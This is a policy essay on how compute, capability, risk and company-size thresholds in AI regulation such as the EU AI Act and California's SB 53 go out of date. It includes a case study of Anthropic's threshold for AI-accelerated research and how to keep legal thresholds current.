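Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that developers would find it impractical to measure every fine-tuned version. This was reasonable in early 2024, but reinforcement learning has since grown from a negligible share to a large part of the compute used to train some models. If a developer now uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, counting only pre-training misses half the total,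 so legal definitions that count more than pre-training have held up better.

They are also harder to apply. A developer that uses one set of synthetic data to train several models, or discards most of the data it generates, has to decide how much of the compute used to generate that data counts toward each model. For a model near the threshold, these decisions can determine whether it crosses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, asks governments to define the calculation more clearly.

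If every company that modified someone else's model counted as a provider, thousands of small firms would have to assess systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore treat a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP of additional training, which few companies do.

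### Capability that slips under the threshold

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. If algorithmic efficiency improves g-fold each year, the compute needed after t years to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP on that date is:

C(t) = 10²⁵ / gᵗ

The table uses three rates from the range of published estimates.

| Yearly gain g | August 2025 | August 2026 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
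| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At threefold a year, a developer in August 2027 could match the 2024 model with a twenty-seventh of the compute. At sixfold, it would need less than half of 10²³ FLOP, the figure at which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. Because the 2024 model used exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute needed to match it would fall below the systemic-risk threshold within days at any of the three rates. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2024 would still take more than 10²⁵ until September 2026 at threefold a year, or until November 2025 at sixfold.

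*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted this erosion and attributed it to better hardware and software. Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford to build a given model, even though the model still needs the same number of operations.

It may do little harm if thresholds stop covering models at the 2024 level. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and by late 2026 models of its class were neither rare nor especially dangerous. Gaps in coverage matter more for abilities that first appeared in 2026. Suppose a developer needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026 to train a model with dangerous hacking skills. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, others could train an equally skilled model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2028, and the model would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold in 2030. If it fell sixfold a year,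 those dates would be summer 2027 and late 2028.

Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 that some of that year's frontier Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train suggests that this starting point may be too high. As SB 53 is written, a model below 10²⁶ is not a frontier model, so its developer does not have to publish the law's required report when releasing it, however capable it is. Anthropic may publish the same information voluntarily, and the law still applies to any model it has trained above the threshold. But lawmakers wanted to cover the most capable models, and within 15 months of the law's signing the threshold no longer reliably identified them.

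Some California legislators foresaw the problem. An early draft of SB 1047 also covered models that needed less compute but could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version left this provision out.

The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities creates a further difficulty. Heim and Koessler read "the most advanced" models as a moving group, so a model is always compared with the frontier at the time. On that reading, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra might no longer have high-impact capabilities in 2028, because newer models would be far ahead of it. It would still be just as able to break into computer networks. Whether it was still dangerous would depend on how much the networks' defenders had improved, which neither training compute nor a comparison with the frontier measures.

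### Ordinary models that climb over it

Larger training budgets push many models above a fixed threshold, even as efficient models stay below it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They expected the world's total AI computing to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold.

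The table gives their median for the cumulative total at the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

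The total number of models above 10²⁵ is forecast to rise each year, and so is the number of new ones, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. This follows from the historical pattern, in which each tenfold range of model size received about ten times as much compute as the range below it. Its models were also ten times as large, so each range contained about the same number of models. In the forecast, about 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it moves up by six-tenths of a range, so the number of new models above a fixed threshold increases by about nine each year.

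Early counts fit the forecast for the EU's threshold. Epoch AI found 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025, including six from the previous two months. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the forecast's median but inside its interval. The intervals also contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning fitted their model to data from those years.

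The forecast of 24 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026 looks more doubtful late in the year. Anthropic's disclosure shows that outsiders can't safely reach that total by assuming every leading model exceeds the threshold. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so a current count has to rely on estimates, which are least reliable for the most efficient developers. If companies have moved compute from large training runs to experiments and inference faster than the forecast assumed, the true number could be well below 24.

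The forecast could also overstate the number of models under EU supervision, because it includes models that nobody sells in Europe and some image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. It could instead be too low, because the underlying database includes only notable models. The Commission's guidelines, published three months after the forecast, make it unlikely that the rules will cover companies that add scaffolds to existing models, because adding a scaffold uses no training compute. Kumar and Manning had thought the rules might cover these companies.

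Even with these reservations, regulators should expect more work. On the median forecast, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grows 2.6-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, and many of the new models will be far from the frontier. Their providers could try to rebut the presumption by showing that their models fall well short of the most advanced ones, but each case would take time and effort from both the company and the Commission.

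The threshold will also protect small developers less and less. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the 10²⁵ FLOP training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost a little over $2 million by the end of 2027. Many start-ups could afford that but not a team to assess systemic risks.

### What the count leaves out

Pistillo and Villalobos sort the main omissions into four categories: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a model into a larger one, and using extra inference compute. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, and the AI Act's recital already covered fine-tuning. The other three are still at least partly unaddressed.

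| Source of ability | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the stronger model that a distilled model learned from | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Inference compute after release | Not counted | Not counted |
| Scaffolds | Not counted | Not counted |

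Distillation is difficult for compute thresholds to handle because the teacher's training run isn't counted in the student's total. Counting the teacher's whole run would be fairer in one sense, but it would put a student with a narrow skill in the same class as its teacher. If ten companies trained students on the same teacher's answers, lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count that run ten times.

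The FLOP count excludes scaffolds because European law distinguishes a model from a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces the recital stating that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The count applies to the model, but the abilities that matter to the public are often those of the system.

The largest omission from training-compute thresholds is inference. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) write in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that the inference compute of leading language models often substantially exceeds their training compute. From 2019 to 2021, before chatbots became popular, inference already accounted for 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning.

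Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that governments consider inference compute when they calculate thresholds. Adding it to the training total would not work, because a model's total inference compute grows with every customer, and a weak but popular chatbot would eventually cross any threshold. The amount of compute a system can spend on a single task would be a better guide to what it can do. But that amount depends on what each customer is willing to pay, which the developer cannot know before release.

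Ansari points out that training-compute counts can also miss capability when compression fits what once needed a data centre into a model small enough for consumer hardware. He examines twenty methods that governments or companies could use to monitor, verify or enforce rules on models in use. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial use, but that does not make them ready to serve as regulation. He finds that the methods' readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and users who might try to defeat them have low or medium capability. He judges none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

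Most of these techniques are ordinary engineering. Developers distil models to make them cheaper to run and build scaffolds to make them useful, and they would do both even if no threshold existed. Punishing evasion alone cannot solve the problem, because a company acting in good faith can end up below the threshold with a very capable model.

### Whether compute still works as a first filter

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have used them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They think regulators should use a threshold as a first filter, to decide which models to examine and to require developers to test those models. The test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

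Despite their different conclusions, both sides regard compute as an imperfect sign of risk and think a threshold chosen in 2023 or 2024 will need to change. Hooker complains that thresholds draw attention to hypothetical future models while existing ones already cause harm. Heim and Koessler would not use compute to deal with those harms either. They say that rules on discrimination, copyright and privacy should apply regardless of a model's compute.

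Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker about how easily a developer can stay below a threshold. Heim and Koessler say compute thresholds are difficult to circumvent because, with the same methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. They treat better methods as natural progress, not circumvention. Hooker sees many loopholes that are easy to exploit, partly because the laws are so loose about how to count compute. Whether a developer made progress or evaded the rule matters when deciding on a penalty, but Hooker has the stronger argument here because a dangerous model below the threshold is missing from the regulator's list in either case.

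Heim and Koessler also disagreed with Hooker about how fast the link between compute and risk was changing. In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected it to weaken gradually, and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Hooker thought it was already changing fast. Evidence from the next two years mostly supported her. Reasoning training improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 probably with a smaller training run, and Anthropic reached the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

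These events also weaken a simpler defence of thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a good reason to use compute thresholds then, but the pattern is no longer reliable.

Most of the small models that Hooker cites as beating larger ones are also newer, so her evidence does not show that compute has stopped mattering. Compute is therefore still useful for ranking models of the same generation, but much less useful for comparing models several years apart, which is what a fixed threshold does.

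A filter can tolerate mistakes if they do little harm. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, which is sceptical of thresholds, accepted them as a way to get a few large companies to talk to the government, but predicted that they would fail as the basis for rules that impose real costs. Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, reach a similar position, arguing that the threshold should be higher when the duties are stricter.

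By that principle, the EU and California have their thresholds the wrong way round. The EU's duties are more demanding than California's, but its threshold is ten times lower. The EU's threshold will cover many models that don't need such close attention, but their providers can argue for release from the duties, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. California's definition of a frontier model has no comparable way to include models below its threshold. Since SB 53 already reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, California did not need such a high compute threshold to protect small companies.

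## How thresholds can stay valid as capabilities rise

Lawmakers can base a threshold on training compute, on what a model can do, on how much harm they expect from it, or on the size of the company that built it. All of these thresholds go out of date, though for different reasons, so lawmakers have to decide how a threshold will change as well as what it measures.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold applies once a model can perform a specified task, or once its developer can no longer rule that out. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for hacking are examples. Better algorithms do not make such a threshold outdated, because a model that can break into a well-defended network crosses it whether its training took 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁷.

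The main difficulty with capability thresholds is measurement. A developer can calculate training compute in advance but cannot test a model until it exists. The result also depends on how the evaluator runs the test. For example, GPT-6 Astra would score above or below an 80% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 depending on which harness the evaluator used. A company that wanted a low score could use a weak scaffold or a small token budget.

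A given ability can also become less dangerous. If software companies used AI to fix most of the weaknesses that AI can find, a model with the same hacking skill would do less harm in 2028 than in 2026.

Companies can reword their own thresholds, too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new definition. The new wording may well be the better test, since a good textbook can also help someone trying to build a weapon. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct a mistake or to avoid a duty.

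### Risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, discuss a more direct approach. A risk threshold states how much expected harm is too much. For one kind of cyberattack, an evaluator might calculate:

extra damage per year = attempts × rise in success rate × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 50 attempts a year, a model raises their success rate from 2% to 5%, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The increase is $15 million a year, so the model passes if the limit is $20 million. But if the number of attempts could be anywhere from 20 to 200, the estimate runs from $6 million to $60 million, and the model could pass or fail.

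The risk limit stays useful over time. Better defences lower the attack success rate used in the calculation, so the rule doesn't have to change. The risk estimates are less reliable. Aviation regulators can ask engineers to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. AI evaluators have no comparable data, and a developer can choose the assumptions that suit it.

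Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and base most decisions on those capabilities. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit.

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with a threshold for the size of the harm but none for its probability, so two developers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its risk is catastrophic.

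### Developer-based thresholds

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead of the model, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They argue that many risks come from how a company operates, including how it protects its models and what it does with unreleased ones. A company above the threshold would have duties covering all of these activities, and could not escape them by training more efficiently or delaying a release.

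Revenue and spending are also easy to check, because accountants already record them. SB 53's $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes a developer's affiliates, which stops a company from avoiding the rule by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. New York's RAISE Act uses the same $500 million figure.

The $500 million revenue threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows. At the 4.7-fold yearly growth that frontier AI companies achieved in 2025, a developer with $23 million in revenue would pass it within two years. Because the threshold uses the previous year's revenue, a developer that first passed it in 2027 would not have the extra duties until January 2028.

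Small companies with dangerous models are the larger problem. A revenue test would miss a laboratory with no product, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence in 2025. A spending test would cover such a laboratory if its budget were large enough, but neither test would cover a start-up that fine-tuned a powerful open-weight model for a few million dollars.

### Combining several triggers

Many rules use more than one trigger, and it matters a lot whether a developer must meet all of them or only one. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

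If a compute test and a company-size test each catch 90% of dangerous models, and their misses are independent, a rule that applies only to models meeting both tests catches 81% of them. Applying the rule to models that meet either test raises that to 99%, but also covers many more harmless models. SB 53 requires both compute and company size for its main duties. In the EU, a model can be classified as having systemic risk either because of its compute or because the Commission designates it.

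Lawmakers can avoid some of this trade-off by using compute only as a first filter for deciding which models to test, as Heim and Koessler propose. They can then set the filter low, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to complete the tests. A regulator still needs the power to order tests of a model below the filter. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

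| Trigger | Who measures it | How it goes out of date | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, before training | Efficient models fall below it | Distil a stronger model, or count generously |
| Capability | Usually the developer, after training | Tests saturate and defences improve | Test weakly, or reword the threshold |
| Risk | The developer or a regulator, by estimate | The limit lasts, but the estimates need constant revision | Choose favourable assumptions |
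| Revenue or research spending | Accountants | Smaller companies gain the same abilities | Stay small, or leave the work to an independent partner |
| Compute first, then capability | The developer, then evaluators | The filter has to fall as algorithms improve | Train just below the filter |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first state what they want a rule to achieve and then choose a threshold that fits that goal. They also want a way to replace the metric itself, not only the threshold's value.

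### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows what happens when a company gets close to a line it drew itself.

In March 2025, Anthropic planned stronger safeguards for a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or that accelerated scaling too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to this threshold among the changes since the previous report.

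Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the wording in force in November 2026. A model now meets the automation test if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, a far higher bar than one entry-level researcher. The acceleration test has become more exact:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline.
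- It compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet the threshold. It is sensible to distinguish researchers' productivity from their company's progress, because the company's progress speeds up by much less.

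### Two versions of the August report

In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it was under the threshold. The Next Web reported that the company's clearest evaluations had stopped showing gains.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall acceleration exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion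 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. But nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%, and most readers would take "less than two" to mean the company was some way below two.

People who knew the evidence still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR called it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July, the last date the report covers. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, whose METR colleagues did the later study of Anthropic's pace in October. She concluded from their report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold.

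### Why the baseline decides the answer

Much of this disagreement could come from the choice of baseline. METR's 1.9-fold estimate is relative to Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's guess about AI's share implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that Anthropic's fastest extended progress without AI was 1.3 times its old average.

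| Current pace, relative to the old average | Relative to the estimated pace without AI | Relative to the fastest past period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

METR's central estimate is almost a doubling under one comparison and well short of one under the other two. Its upper estimate, threefold, counts as a doubling under all three. Cotra could therefore be right that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but the researchers who doubted it could also be reading the evidence reasonably. A policy could remove much of this ambiguity by fixing the baseline as a published number, such as a certain number of points a year on a named index.

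Deciding how much of a speed-up to attribute to AI is a harder problem to fix. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. In August the company was fairly confident that other factors had caused the acceleration of 2025, but it also thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. If the policy required proof that AI was responsible, this uncertainty could keep the company below the threshold indefinitely. Asking only whether a substantial AI contribution is plausible avoids that problem, but a speed-up caused by rapid hiring could then trigger safeguards.

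### A threshold met by expectation

On 26 October, in the first filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and in the amended prospectus, as quoted by Zinner, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

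Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

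Including expectations makes the threshold more useful as a warning. Benchmark scores for finished models reflect research done months earlier, so a company that waits for a doubling to appear in its scores will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a measurement. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not share them. Anthropic has not said publicly which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when it expects it.

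Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company's policy is to record all critical AI development work and use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks for misalignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes security and monitoring as steps the company meant to have taken by the time it reached the threshold. If so, the eight days between "may imminently meet" and "met" were far too short to serve as a warning. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

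### Who decides

Anthropic wrote the definition, held the evidence, judged whether it had crossed the line and chose the response. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the company can also change the policy at any time, and describes it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework places no binding limits on internal deployment, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

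Anthropic also sets other important boundaries for itself. Its 14-day wait before using a new model for research exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

Outside review has improved this arrangement but has not changed who controls the evidence. The February risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. For the November study, METR had much greater access and the right to disclose that redactions had been made, but Brinsa notes that it worked from records and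 interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not do so in August.

To Anthropic's credit, it invited METR in and then reported that it had met its own threshold, shortly before a listing in which bad news could have cost it money. It reported this in a filing where false statements carry legal penalties. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Five days before the filing, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, a report on where the company stood against its policy.

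A law could keep the useful parts of this threshold, including the word "expect", but give the decision to a regulator. The regulator would need access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted and a deadline for reaching its own conclusion.

### Powers to revise a legal threshold

Lawmakers can make a threshold easier to revise by letting an agency change it. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to change the compute threshold by "delegated act" when needed to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for more time. With drafting and consultation, a change would probably take six months to a year. The Act sets no schedule for updates, so the Commission can leave an outdated number in place.

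The Commission can designate a single model as having systemic risk without changing the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which the Commission can revise by delegated act. The criteria include the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results and autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. They are much closer to a capability threshold than the 10²⁵ figure is. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that deserves attention. To use these powers, the Commission needs staff who can find such models and defend its decisions in court.

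California has a regular review but no comparable power. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers, but only the legislature can change them. An amendment passed in autumn 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If the department bases its first recommendations on evidence from mid-2026, that evidence will be about 18 months old by then.

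### What an 18-month delay means

Suppose capability, measured by time horizon, doubles every four months. In 18 months it doubles 4.5 times and grows by a factor of:

2^(18/4) = 2^4.5 ≈ 23

A rule designed for agents that can do a day's work would take effect when the best agents could do more than four weeks' work. Its tests and safeguards would be designed for a much weaker system, though agents that can do tasks 23 times as long are not necessarily 23 times as dangerous.

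| Time needed to change the rule | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

Cutting the delay from 18 months to six helps more than a slowdown to a seven-month doubling time would. Legislators can do even better by writing the next stage of a rule in advance, with a trigger that puts it into force.

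For example, suppose they want a duty in place before agents can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the best agents can now do 40-hour tasks. If that length doubles every four months, agents will reach 160 hours in eight months. The table assumes that a regulator needs two months to confirm that a model has crossed an automatic trigger.

| Approach | When the duty starts | Horizon at that time | If progress stops at 100 hours |
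|---|---|---|---|
| Begin an amendment once agents reach 160 hours | Month 26 | 3,620 hours | Nobody begins the amendment |
| Begin an amendment now | Month 18 | 905 hours | Legislators prepare a duty that nobody needs |
| Automatic trigger at 160 hours | Month 10 | 226 hours | The duty never starts |
| Automatic trigger at 80 hours | Month 6 | 113 hours | The duty starts and remains, without the danger |

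Only the trigger with a safety margin takes effect on time, but it is also the only automatic trigger that would cost companies money if progress stalled. If the duty cost each of six developers $20 million a year, they would pay $120 million a year for protection they didn't need. With about a 5% chance of a plateau, the expected waste would be $6 million a year. If progress continued, starting two months early would cost the six developers a total of $20 million. Those sums are small compared with the harm that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, but they would be hard to justify for a minor risk. A duty to keep records should have a wide margin, while a ban on release should require stronger evidence.

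### Margins between tests

A safety margin also has to cover progress between tests. If developers test every six months and horizons double every four, a model's horizon can grow 2.8-fold between tests. Measurements can also be wrong, and allowing for a 2.3-fold error in the horizon, as in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, raises the margin to about 6.5-fold. A regulator worried about 160-hour tasks would then have to act when a model's measured horizon reached about 25 hours, a level GPT-6 Astra had already passed by September 2026. With tests every three months, the regulator could wait until about 41 hours.

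Testing more often is a precaution, and it can also help avoid over-regulation. Each extra round of tests costs money, but it lets the regulator wait longer before restricting models.

Companies can also schedule tests by progress instead of the calendar. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months. If progress were twice as fast, the increase would take half as long, and the test it triggers would come sooner without any amendment to the policy. But only the developer can calculate effective compute, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely. A fixed maximum interval, like Anthropic's three months, limits the delay if a developer underestimates its own progress.

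Duties to forecast the next risk tier, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, serve a similar purpose, but a forecast helps only if developers act on it. If better security takes a year to install, the work has to start three doublings before the dangerous level, or at 20 hours if the danger begins at 160. A rule could require developers to start preparing once the next tier is forecast to arrive sooner than the safeguards could be ready. Developers have an incentive to forecast a late date, so a regulator should be able to compare old forecasts with what happened.

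### Indexes and expiry dates

A threshold can follow the frontier automatically. For example, a law might cover every model within 10 ECI points of the best one. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a model that led the index would stay covered for about eight and a half months. The regulator's workload would stay manageable because old models would drop out as new ones arrived.

But those old models would keep their abilities. An index is a good way to decide which models deserve close study, but not when a dangerous model no longer needs protection from theft. The duty to protect a model should depend on what it can do and how well others can defend against it. Companies could also distort an index by keeping their best models unreleased, unless the regulator counted internal models.

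Lawmakers could instead lower a compute threshold on a fixed schedule. If it fell threefold a year to match better algorithms, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ by the end of 2027 would bring in about 70 more models. If algorithms had stopped improving, those models would be no more capable than the ones lawmakers originally left out.

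An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces legislators to reconsider a rule. This is useful if AI progress stalls, because rules that nobody needs lapse unless someone defends them. But if progress continues and the legislature is deadlocked, a rule could lapse just when models become more dangerous. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting only the numerical threshold expire, not the whole rule. If they failed to agree on a new compute threshold, for example, the agency's latest recommendation could apply until they did.

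### Certainty, capacity and over-reach

Developers need to know which rules apply before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute and revenue thresholds do well on these criteria, but capability thresholds do badly, particularly those that depend on what a developer expects.

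Automatic triggers also make private measurements legally important. If a law had set its threshold at a 50% horizon of two and a half hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it when METR changed its tasks, although the model had not changed. A legislature could prevent this by naming a fixed version of a test, but a fixed test eventually saturates. A safer law would let a public agency choose the tests, publish its reasons and give developers a short time to object.

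Any such agency will need far more staff than a regulator that only collects documents. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 40 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027. If evaluators spent 20 working days on each, as the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations, the work would keep about four teams busy all year. Quick screening tests could clear most of these models, so that only the few approaching a dangerous level would need long evaluations.

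An agency with the power to change thresholds could lower them until they covered companies the legislature meant to leave alone, or raise them under industry pressure until they covered nobody. To limit this power in advance, legislators might let the agency move a compute threshold up or down by no more than a factor of ten, require it to publish its evidence, and let any affected developer appeal. Within those limits the agency could act in months, while changing the law's purpose would still require a vote by the legislature.
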